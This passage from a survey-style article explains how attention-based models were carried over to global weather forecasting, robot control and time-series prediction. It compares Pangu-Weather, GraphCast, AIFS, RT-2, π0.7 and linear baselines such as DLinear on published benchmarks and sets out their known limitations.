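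The network takes the state at one time and predicts the state a fixed interval later. Feeding the prediction back in extends the forecast, but errors accumulate with every pass. Bi and colleagues therefore trained four networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combined them so that each forecast needs the fewest passes. A seven-day forecast takes seven 24-hour steps instead of 28 six-hour ones. Training each network on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 took 16 days on 192 graphics processors, and accuracy was still improving when the budget ran out.

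Most papers report how accurately a model predicts the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, roughly the middle of the atmosphere, five days ahead. Pangu-Weather's error was equivalent to about 30 metres, compared with 34 metres for ECMWF's physics-based model. Pangu-Weather produced a forecast in 1.4 seconds on one graphics processor.

### GraphCast: no attention at all

A month later, Lam and colleagues at Google published GraphCast. They avoided a transformer because full attention over a million grid points would need too much memory, and used a graph network with the encode-process-decode design that Battaglia and colleagues had described in 2018. The input is the current state and the one six hours earlier, with 227 weather values per grid point at each time. One step works like this:

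1. An encoder passes information from 1,038,240 grid points to 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe. The nodes come from a 20-sided solid whose triangles are split into four, six times over.
2. In each of 16 layers, nodes exchange learned messages along the edges that connect them. The graph keeps the long edges from the coarse early versions of the solid as well as the short ones, so information can travel far in a few layers.
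3. A decoder returns the result to the grid as a change Y, and the network adds it to the current state: X_next = X_now + Y.

Finally, the model adds its predicted change to the current weather, which is a residual connection applied to the whole forecast. This suits the task because the weather six hours from now usually resembles the weather now. During training, Lam and colleagues gradually increased the number of consecutive six-hour forecasts that counted towards the loss from one to 12, or three days.

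| | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Main component | Attention within windows | Messages on a graph |
| Training data | ERA5, 1979–2017 | ERA5, 1979–2017 |
| Grid | 0.25°, 13 heights | 0.25°, 37 heights |
| Parameters | About 256 million | 36.7 million |
| Training | 192 GPUs, 16 days for each of four networks | 32 TPUs, about four weeks |

GraphCast had a lower error than HRES on 90.3 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast time. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, which counted least in the training loss. GraphCast also beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2 percent of 252 targets.

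Models built on two unrelated components thus overtook the physics-based forecast within weeks of each other, using the same archive, training years and error measures. Ryan Keisler's even smaller graph network, with 6.7 million parameters and a coarser grid, had come close earlier in 2022. In *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, Bonavita (2023) describes its scores as comparable with ECMWF's. Bonavita, who works at ECMWF, credits high-quality reanalyses with making all these efforts possible.

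This is good evidence that the shared data and tests mattered at least as much as attention, though nobody has run a controlled comparison. Design still made a difference. FourCastNet, also trained on ERA5 at the same resolution, had an error of about 49 metres on the five-day test, far worse than the physics-based model.

### From research to operations

Attention was applied to global weather forecasting within five and a half years of the 2017 Transformer, and Pangu-Weather immediately matched the best existing method on average scores. ECMWF began using an attention-based model routinely 27 months later.

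The centre began running outside models semi-operationally in August 2023, according to Bonavita. It also developed its own Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), described in *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024). The AIFS combines the two approaches, with a graph network as encoder and decoder and a windowed transformer in between. By mid-2024 it was running four times a day as an experiment. It became operational on 25 February 2025, alongside the physics-based system, and ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20 percent and about a thousandfold reduction in energy use per forecast. In the University of Reading's *ECMWF AI forecasts become operational* (2025), Andrew Charlton-Perez called it the first AI-based model in operation at a major forecasting centre.

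Much of the work in between had little to do with architecture. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, describe several parts of it:

- After training on ERA5, the developers fine-tuned the network on the analyses that ECMWF produces every day, since real forecasts start from those.
- They added variables that users need, such as solar radiation and the wind 100 metres above the ground, for energy companies.
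- They added a final layer that keeps rainfall from going below zero and limits snowfall to a fraction of total precipitation. Earlier versions had predicted too much light rain.
- They rebuilt the model in shared open-source software, so that others can reproduce and trace each training run.

ECMWF also spent months collecting reactions from national weather services, and it committed to supporting the AIFS around the clock once the model became operational. Trust depends partly on individual events, and the AIFS had an early success in January 2025, when it accurately forecast the snowstorm on the American Gulf Coast four days ahead, even though such storms occur there roughly once a century.

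The first version gave only one forecast at a time. Forecasters usually want an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the outcome is. ECMWF (2025) added a 51-member AIFS ensemble on 1 July 2025.

### Why the forecasts were too smooth

The demand for ensembles is connected with the best-known weakness of the early models. They were trained on squared error, which rewards understating a storm's strength when its location is uncertain. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 40 hectopascals at either place A or place B, with equal odds. A forecast of a full-strength storm at A is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong at both places, with a total squared error of 40² + 40² = 3,200, so its average error is 1,600. A forecast of a half-strength storm at both places always has an error of 20² + 20² = 800, so it scores better even though it is certain to be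 wrong about the storm's strength.

Bonavita found this smoothing in Pangu-Weather, which was trained to minimize absolute error, a loss with a similar effect. Its forecasts lost detail at scales below about 500 to 700 km, despite its 28 km grid. Its forecast of Typhoon Doksuri five and a half days ahead had a central pressure of 986 hectopascals, compared with 957 in the forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model and 944 in the real storm. The winds were also too weak and not in the right proportion to the pressure field.

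However, smoothing does not explain all of the advantage in average scores. When Lam and colleagues blurred the HRES and GraphCast forecasts, each by the amount that minimised its error, GraphCast still did better on 88 percent of targets.

One remedy is a different loss. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) fine-tuned models with a loss that separates errors in the strength of a pattern from errors in its position, and removed most of the fine-scale smoothing. Another remedy is to train for an ensemble. The AIFS ensemble does this with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

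CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are two randomly chosen members, and E is an average. The second term improves the score when members differ from each other. In the example, if half the members predict a 40-hectopascal drop at A and half predict none, the score is 20 − 10 = 10 whichever happens. If every member predicts a drop of 20, the score is 20, which is worse. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, gets a similar result by using the diffusion method from image generation to produce each member.

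Single forecasts are still overly smooth. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) reports that a Swiss model with a 1 km grid performs well in average conditions but has this problem. The model's developers are now training probabilistic versions.

Learned models may owe some of their accuracy to a less obvious departure from physics. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very fast and spread to larger scales, a process known as the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that learned models lack this rapid growth, and traced the gap to training data that leave out small and fast processes. When they ran Pangu-Weather's one-hour network alone, disturbances grew much more like those in a physics-based model, but useful forecasts lasted only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour network. Coarse data seem to let a network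 learn the average effect of small processes without their errors. If so, the network's ensembles may not give reliable estimates of how far ahead the weather is predictable.

### Record-breaking weather

A model with low average error could still fail on the rare events that matter most. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 when a grid point broke its 1979–2017 record for that month, including 162,751 heat records. HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third network, FuXi, on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all forecast times. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit.

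Scoring only the cases in which a record occurred has a known flaw, because it does not penalise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, and HRES still did better. But Zhang later co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which reports a more mixed result: HRES tends to do better on observed records, while the networks generally do better on weighted scores that include false alarms. One of those scores is not neutral either, since it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. The networks miss more records, and HRES raises more false alarms. These differences came mainly from forecasts being systematically too high or too low, which users can correct, and much less from an inability to tell dangerous situations from ordinary ones.

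The strongest reply, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), compares AI ensembles with numerical ones. It tested GenCast and Google's newer WeatherNext 2 on heat over land in 2022. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

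| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| The same, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

After a simple statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble predicts most of the records it had missed, which suggests that its members were too cool and too similar. But the corrected ensemble also predicts too many records, and the learned ensembles still have better Brier scores. The evidence is strongest for heat, since Wessel and colleagues did not examine cold or wind, and they tested only one year.

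Results for tropical cyclones are mixed too. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use improved on ECMWF's ensemble by more near cyclones than they did globally. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than traditional models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns.

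### Dependence on physics-based analyses

The learned models replace only the forecasting step of the physics-based system. The AIFS learned from analyses that ECMWF made with a physics-based model, and each of its forecasts starts from another such analysis. Lam and colleagues acknowledged this dependence in 2022 and said that GraphCast should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional methods.

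This dependence has caused problems. After the AIFS became operational, it began to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF (2026) called "Rain Pox". One cause was an upgrade to the physics-based system that had changed the soil moisture in the starting conditions. Before the next upgrade, tests showed that the AIFS ensemble would again perform worse with the new analyses. ECMWF therefore fine-tuned a second version on data from the upgraded system and introduced it with the upgrade on 12 May 2026. A network tuned to one source of analyses can need retraining whenever that source changes, even if the change is an improvement.

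ECMWF still runs the two systems side by side, but it is also trying to remove the dependence. On 3 November 2026 it described a real-time prototype, AI-DOP, that uses only observations, with no reanalysis for training and no analysis to start from. The model, a version of the AIFS, steps through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows and then continues into the future. It can produce a forecast within minutes of the last observations arriving, but it must cope with gaps, delays and faulty readings that data assimilation would otherwise handle. So far it uses only some of the available observations. ECMWF has also started to produce ERA5's successor, ERA6, and expects the first parts towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

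## Robots: reusing trained models as well as architecture

Weather forecasters had ERA5 and protein researchers had the PDB before attention reached their fields. Robotics had no comparable dataset. The web contains billions of photographs and sentences, but very few records of the motor commands that made a robot arm pick up a cup. Developers therefore reused trained weights as well as the transformer architecture. They started with models trained on web images and text, then fine-tuned them to control robots.

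### From camera images to motor commands

A robot policy maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Most current policies take camera images, a text instruction and the robot's joint angles as input. A ViT turns the images into patch tokens, and a lookup table turns the instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl", into text tokens. Multiplying the joint angles by a learned matrix can turn them into tokens too. With all of these in one sequence, the token for "apple" can attend directly to the image patches that show one. Choosing how to represent the output movement is harder.

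Researchers were using transformers for robot imitation by 2021, a transfer lag of at most four years. In June of that year, a group from Berkeley, Facebook and Google published Decision Transformer, which treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence. Its input is a recorded episode in the form

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward at one step and R the total reward still to come. In a game that gives 1 point at step 3 and 2 points at step 5, R₁ is 3 and R₄ is 2. From many such recordings, the network learns which actions tend to precede which scores. A user then enters a high value for R₁, and the network produces actions that fit it. On Atari games and simulated robots, this did as well as or better than specialised methods that learn from recordings.

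DeepMind's Gato, from May 2022, put many more kinds of data into one sequence. A single transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a real arm, all with the same weights. In December, Google followed with RT-1, a 35-million-parameter transformer for real robots. It learned from about 130,000 demonstrations that 13 robots recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports that RT-1 set the standard on tasks like those in the paper when it appeared.

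### RT-2: movements written as text

RT-2, which Google DeepMind published in July 2023, started from two existing vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. Such models take images and text and produce text. Brohan and colleagues added no new layers. They made movements look like text instead:

1. At each step, the policy specifies eight things: whether to stop, how far to move the gripper along three axes, how far to rotate it about three axes, and how far to open it.
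2. The program divides the range of each continuous value into 256 equal bins. If the gripper can move up to 5 cm either way, each bin is about 0.4 mm wide, and a movement of +1 cm falls in bin 153.
3. Each bin number becomes a token. PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1,000. For PaLM-E, the team reassigned the 256 least-used tokens.
4. The model receives the camera image and a question asking what the robot should do to carry out the instruction. One of its answers was "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". During robot tasks, the program allows only valid action tokens.
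5. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

The team trained the models to predict the next token, as ordinary language models do. They mixed the original web data with RT-1's demonstrations, which made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. They call this co-fine-tuning.

The evaluation took about 6,000 trials on real robots. The table gives success rates in percent. MOO is an earlier system that uses a vision-language model only to point out the relevant object.

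| Model | Seen tasks | Unseen objects (hard) | Unseen surroundings (hard) | Average of all unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 92 | 43 | 14 | 32 |
| MOO | 75 | 48 | 3 | 35 |
| RT-2 with PaLI-X, 55 billion | 91 | 62 | 35 | 62 |
| RT-2 with PaLM-E, 12 billion | 93 | 76 | 33 | 62 |

The web-trained weights made no difference on familiar tasks and nearly doubled success on unfamiliar ones. The PaLM-E result needs a caveat because the model had already trained on robot images similar to some of the test scenes, though not on the movements.

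A second experiment used 38 instructions that required knowledge absent from the demonstrations, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift or a banana to the sum of two plus one. Each model attempted each instruction five times. RT-1 succeeded in 17 percent of trials, the PaLM-E version of RT-2 in 40 percent and the PaLI-X version in 60 percent.

To separate web pretraining from robot data, Brohan and colleagues trained the PaLI-X version in several ways and repeated the unseen tests.

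| Parameters | Starting weights | Data in the final stage | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Random | Robot only | 9% |
| 5 billion | Web-trained | Robot only | 42% |
| 5 billion | Web-trained | Robot and web | 44% |
| 55 billion | Web-trained | Robot only | 52% |
| 55 billion | Web-trained | Robot and web | 63% |

The 33-percentage-point gain from pretraining at 5 billion parameters overstates the benefit, because a network that large is a poor choice for learning from 130,000 demonstrations alone. RT-1 scored 32 percent on the same tests with less than a hundredth of the parameters. The web-trained 5-billion-parameter model beat RT-1 by 12 points, and the largest web-trained model beat it by about 30. Pretrained weights do not always help. Two other baselines, which reused image encoders trained for robotics, averaged only 10 and 12 percent.

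RT-2 learned no new movements from web data. It could apply "pick up" and "move near" to new objects, but it did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding a towel, or grasping an object by its handle.

### Adding a module for continuous motion

RT-2 generates its movements one token at a time, which is slow. The largest version produced one to three actions per second and ran on Google's servers because it was too big for a robot. The π0 family, which the American company Physical Intelligence began in October 2024, keeps the pretrained vision-language model but generates movements with a second, smaller transformer called an action expert.

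*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes the version from April 2026. The larger part of the model starts from the weights of Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model from Google, and takes up to four camera views, including some recent history. The action expert, which has 860 million parameters, attends to the larger part's internal vectors and produces 50 consecutive actions at once, or one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of those actions before switching to a newer plan.

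The action expert learns to turn noise into movements much as SimpleFold turns noise into atomic coordinates, and it needs only five steps. It receives the current step number through the normalisation, as in the Diffusion Transformer. Generating movements from noise avoids the averaging that smoothed the early weather forecasts. If half the demonstrations pass a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path hits the cup, but a generative network can produce a path on one side.

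During training, the vision-language model learns from movements written as tokens, which Ai and colleagues consider a more stable signal than the action expert's gradients. Those gradients do not flow back into the vision-language model.

The other main change is that the prompt can include more than the instruction. In training, it can also give the example's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, a label for mistakes, and images of how the scene should look a few seconds later. When the robot is working, a separate image generator supplies those images. The labels let the company train on clumsy demonstrations and failures, then request quality 5 with no mistakes. Decision Transformer had used the same idea by including a high target score in the model's input.

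### Unseen homes, new bodies and long tasks

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) notes that "every home is different", and the company considers generalisation a greater challenge than agility. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure published an unusually large test of generalisation. Humanoid robots running its Helix 2.5 model tried to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

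According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, tidying a room meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, partial success earned no credit, and a single safety intervention made the trial a failure. However, the robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new.

A trained model can also work on a different robot body. Physical Intelligence had collected its laundry demonstrations mostly on small, light arms and had none from the UR5e, a longer and heavier industrial arm. *π0.7* (2026) tested the model on folding shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, and it succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten expert operators, who had controlled robots remotely for an average of 375 hours but had never folded shirts with this one, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. The model also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller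 arms had tilted the gripper.

Most developers still train a model on a new robot before using it there. *LM-X* (2026) reports 80 percent success on two tasks, with 20 trials of each, on a robot absent from the model's pretraining. The model was first trained on demonstrations from that robot.

Long tasks remain harder. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single command, but could when a person told it each step, such as "open the air fryer". Physical Intelligence then trained a second model on those spoken steps to replace the person, and the results were about the same. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on tasks in its training data and 60 to 80 percent of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Some of these may not be entirely new, since the developers acknowledge that so large a dataset may contain related skills. *From Foundation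 to Application* (2026) reports a similar drop for LingBot-VLA-2.0 and the older π0.5, which both did worse at long tasks on wheeled robots when the objects and starting positions were unfamiliar.

### What web data leaves out

Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundation Models in Robotics* that web text and images contain no robot actions, no streams of sensor readings and no interaction with the physical world. A photograph of a hand squeezing a sponge, for example, doesn't record how hard it squeezes. RT-2's failures illustrate the consequence. In one test it moved to the correct object, a pen, and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the table.

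Developers have to supply this information in other ways. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes fingertip touch sensors, cameras in the palms, and a low-level controller trained entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments. Neither the sensor readings nor the controller came from a language model.

Timing is a separate problem, because a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 17 cm between decisions if the robot makes three per second. Figure's 2025 design, *Helix*, used a slow vision-language model to interpret the scene and a fast policy to issue commands 200 times per second, which cuts the distance between commands to 2.5 mm. Physical Intelligence trains π0.7 with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that the robot's motion stays smooth while the model computes the next plan.

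Reliability suffers because errors multiply. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 percent of the time and the robot cannot recover from a failure, the whole task succeeds only

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of the time. Each step would have to succeed 99 percent of the time to bring the total to 90 percent. A language model can often produce a second draft at little cost, but a robot may already have broken the plate.

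### The shortage of robot data

RT-2's web data came mainly from a collection of about 10 billion image-text pairs, and Google kept the best billion. Those kept pairs outnumbered the robot demonstrations by more than 7,000 to one. Robot datasets have grown a great deal since.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the movements |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 2022 | About 130,000 demonstrations | 13 robots in an office kitchen |
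| RDT2 | Over 10,000 hours | People using a hand-held device |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 2026 | Over 100,000 hours | Real-world trajectories |
| Figure's Index, 2026 | About 35 minutes added every second | People going about ordinary tasks |

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a dataset about as long as a person's waking hours over 17 years. The resulting model succeeded in only 57.4 percent of attempts on RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark, but that was 10.8 points better than the previous best.

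Collecting demonstrations on robots is expensive because each hour occupies a machine and usually a trained operator. The hand-held device in *RDT2* collects them without a robot, and people can take it into many homes. Figure goes further and films people. Its *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes, and Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success*, reports that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film their chores. At 35 minutes per second, Index would grow by about 50,000 hours a day. If Figure kept up that rate for a year and spent the full billion on it, each hour would cost roughly $54. That money would buy video of human hands, which still has to be translated into movements a robot can make.

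### From demonstrations to paid work

RT-2 appeared within months of the vision-language models it reused, but more than three years later robots of this kind are only beginning to do paid work. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets companies adapt its models. One customer, Actor, uses them in an unoccupied wheel loader that fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah. Another, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly after four days of work with the service.

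The announcement gives no success rates, and a wheel loader filling trucks doesn't show that a model can work unsupervised in a kitchen. According to the announcement, customers adapt a model by collecting demonstrations, training it on them, testing it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to collect next. They had to do this for garments that arrived inside out and for parts that landed in the wrong position. Most of the models ran on remote servers, so unreliable network connections caused problems for some customers. Pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but each new job still requires its own testing.

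In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) sees a substantial gap between household robots' demonstrations and dependable work. Figure's own results support this, because a robot that fails at 44 percent of its chores needs someone nearby to finish them.

### More data or a different design

Figure proposes to close that gap with more data, and supports this with a controlled experiment. It trained two models with the same architecture, settings and task demonstrations. The one pretrained on Index reached 56 percent in the unseen homes, and the one that started from random weights reached 9 percent. Figure also reports that success rises predictably with the amount of pretraining data. According to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), competitors say the model does not really generalise at all. That seems too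 harsh given the sixfold difference in homes the robots had never entered, but three practised chores are a narrow basis for a general law.

The experiment also gives some reason to question the value of web-trained weights. Helix 02 started from a vision-language model, whereas Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned from Index alone. With half as much adaptation data, Helix 2.5 performed as well in unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single familiar site. But neither of the two models in Figure's controlled test started from a vision-language model, so the result doesn't show whether web-trained weights would have helped.

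Other researchers focus more on what a model learns from the data it already has. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) presents VLAct, which adds a pretraining stage designed to improve the model's internal representations. On two-arm tasks, it succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a baseline. But the baseline skipped this pretraining, and each task had only ten trials, so the result is weak evidence that better representations can replace more data. Runway's open-weight model *Praxis-1* instead starts from weights pretrained on video, which at least shows motion.

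The clearest evidence on the dispute comes from Physical Intelligence and suggests that data and design depend on each other. The company trained eight versions of π0.7 on four sets of laundry demonstrations, ranging from the best 30 percent to all of them, using each set once with the labels for speed and quality and once without. With the labels, performance kept improving as the sets grew, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell, but without them more data could make the model worse. In another test, removing the most varied fifth of the training data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth. More hours of the same few chores may therefore help less than Figure's totals suggest.

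Since September 2026, general-purpose models have challenged both camps. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on its index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated robot model, and credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with the recent acceleration. Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of their tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Playground projects that within a year the best system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, but this extrapolates from those three months, and Playground sells evaluations of robot models.

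Dedicated models are also still improving. Google DeepMind released a new one on 10 November, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable yet. A specialised model from the Chinese company Manifold AI ranks first on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, with a success rate of 36 percent, ahead of entries from OpenAI, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

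## Time series: a transfer that simple models beat

A robot's joint angles, recorded at regular intervals, form a time series, as do a town's hourly electricity load, the traffic on a motorway and a shop's daily sales. Forecasters have applied statistical methods to series like these since the 1970s. ARIMA predicts the next value from recent values and recent forecast errors. Exponential smoothing (ETS) keeps running estimates of a series' level, trend and seasonal pattern, and updates them with each new value. The seasonal naive method repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. All three take little computation on a single series, so attention-based models had to forecast more accurately to justify their extra computation. For several years they did not, although published results suggested that they did.

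### Why attention seemed suited to the task

Electricity load at six in the evening usually resembles the load at the same hour a day and a week earlier. A recurrent network has to carry information from the week before through 168 hourly steps, whereas attention connects the two hours directly. *Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gave these short connections as a reason to use transformers for long forecasts, after finding that an LSTM became unreliable more than about 48 steps ahead. LogTrans had already applied attention to time series in 2019, so the transfer lag was at most two and a half years.

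Informer's changes mainly reduce the computation that attention needs. When a query's weights are nearly equal, attention returns roughly the average of the values, so Informer computes full attention only for the queries with the least even weights, about 33 for a series of 720 steps. It also halves the sequence length between layers and predicts all the forecast steps in one pass instead of feeding each prediction back in to get the next.

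The team tested Informer on electricity consumption, weather and a new dataset called ETT, which contains two years of oil temperatures and loads from power-grid transformers in two Chinese counties. In forecasts of a single variable, Informer's squared error was on average 49 percent lower than that of three established methods (ARIMA, Prophet and DeepAR) at 168 steps ahead, and 65 percent lower at 720 steps.

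Informer won a best-paper award at AAAI, a major AI conference, and more designs followed. Autoformer (2021) separates a series into a smooth trend and a seasonal remainder. It also replaces attention with autocorrelation, which measures how well a series matches a delayed copy of itself (*A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis*, 2025). FEDformer (2022) works with the series' frequencies. Both models had lower errors than Informer on a shared set of benchmarks.

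### A single linear layer

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) suspected in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that much of this progress came from predicting the whole forecast period at once. The older methods in those comparisons predicted one step at a time, so their errors accumulated. Informer's own tests give this some support. When a version of Informer forecast step by step, its error was about the same at 336 steps but nearly doubled at 480, from 0.198 to 0.392.

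To test the idea, Zeng and colleagues used about the simplest model that predicts everything at once:

x̂ = W x

Here x contains the last L values, x̂ contains the next T values, and W is a matrix of T × L learned weights. Suppose a café sells 10, 20 and 60 coffees on Monday morning, afternoon and evening, then 14, 22 and 66 on Tuesday. One possible W doubles each Tuesday value and subtracts the matching Monday value, which continues the trend:

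2 × 14 − 10 = 18

2 × 22 − 20 = 24

2 × 66 − 60 = 72

Another W gives each day a weight of one half and predicts 12, 21 and 63. Training finds the weights that best fit the past data. Each weight applies to a fixed position, so the forecast automatically depends on the order of the data. Swapping Monday's morning and afternoon figures would change the first forecast above from 18 to 8.

A variant called DLinear separates the trend from the remainder, as Autoformer does, and gives each its own linear layer. The table lists mean squared errors for forecasts 96 steps ahead on five of the nine datasets. The data are standardised, so always predicting the average would give an error of roughly 1.

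| Dataset | DLinear | FEDformer | Informer | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
| ETTh1 (hourly ETT data) | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.865 | 1.295 |

The best linear variant beat the best transformer on all nine datasets, usually by 20 to 50 percent. On exchange rates, even repeating the last value beat every transformer.

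The comparison was uneven because the linear models received the last 336 values and the transformers only 96. With 96 values, a plain linear layer had an error of 0.400 on ETTh1, slightly worse than FEDformer's. But longer inputs helped the transformers little. In *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) later ran FEDformer with six input lengths and kept the best result, and its error on road traffic fell only to 0.576.

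Zeng and colleagues also shuffled the input values at random to see whether the models used the order. The table shows how much the error rose, averaged over four forecast lengths.

| Dataset | Linear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ETTh1 | 81% | 73% | 57% | 2% |

Informer made almost no use of order on either dataset, despite its position encodings. FEDformer and Autoformer clearly did use order on ETTh1, where the daily cycle is strong, so the criticism applies much less to them. Zeng and colleagues then simplified Informer in stages. On ETTh1, replacing its attention with linear layers cut the error from 0.865 to 0.613, and reducing the whole network to one linear layer cut it to 0.400.

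The benchmarks suited the linear models. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) shows that a linear layer learns repeating cycles easily but struggles with series that have no cycle or with several series whose cycles differ in length. Too little data may also have held the transformers back. Zeng and colleagues doubted this because training on one year of traffic data worked about as well as training on the full set. But the full set was only 1.4 times as long, and vision transformers had needed a far larger increase in data to overtake ResNets.

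### Changing what counts as a token

Nie and colleagues replied with PatchTST, which kept an ordinary transformer encoder but changed its input. Most earlier designs treated each time step as a token, although a single hourly reading means little. PatchTST groups 16 consecutive steps into a patch, much as the Vision Transformer groups pixels, and starts a new patch every 8 steps. An input of 336 steps becomes 42 tokens, which reduces the number of attention scores from 112,896 to 1,764.

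PatchTST also processes each series separately with the same weights. Earlier transformers had combined all the series in each token, such as the readings of 862 road sensors. Nie and colleagues tested each of the two changes on its own, again for forecasts 96 steps ahead.

| Model | Weather | Road traffic | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.152 | 0.367 | 0.130 |
| Separate series, no patches | 0.164 | 0.397 | 0.136 |
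| Patches, combined series | 0.168 | 0.595 | 0.196 |
| DLinear | 0.176 | 0.410 | 0.140 |

Handling each series separately helped more than using patches, especially for traffic and electricity, and the linear models already did this. With both changes, attention finally outperformed a linear layer on these three datasets, by 7 to 14 percent, and matched it on ETTh1.

### Removing the language model

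Other researchers reused trained weights as well as the architecture. They passed numerical series through a language model such as GPT-2 or LLaMA, hoping that what it had learned about sequences in text would carry over. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), Tan, Merrill and colleagues took three such forecasters and either removed the language model or replaced it with a single attention layer or transformer block. They left the other parts in place and trained each version on 13 datasets.

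Each forecaster was compared with its simplified versions 26 times, using two error measures per dataset. At least one simplified version beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. These counts favour the simplified versions, because the best of three is compared with a single original. Time-LLM also did worse in these runs than in its original paper. The squared errors reported there are lower than those of every simplified version on six of eight datasets, so the evidence against Time-LLM's accuracy is weaker than its 26 losses suggest.

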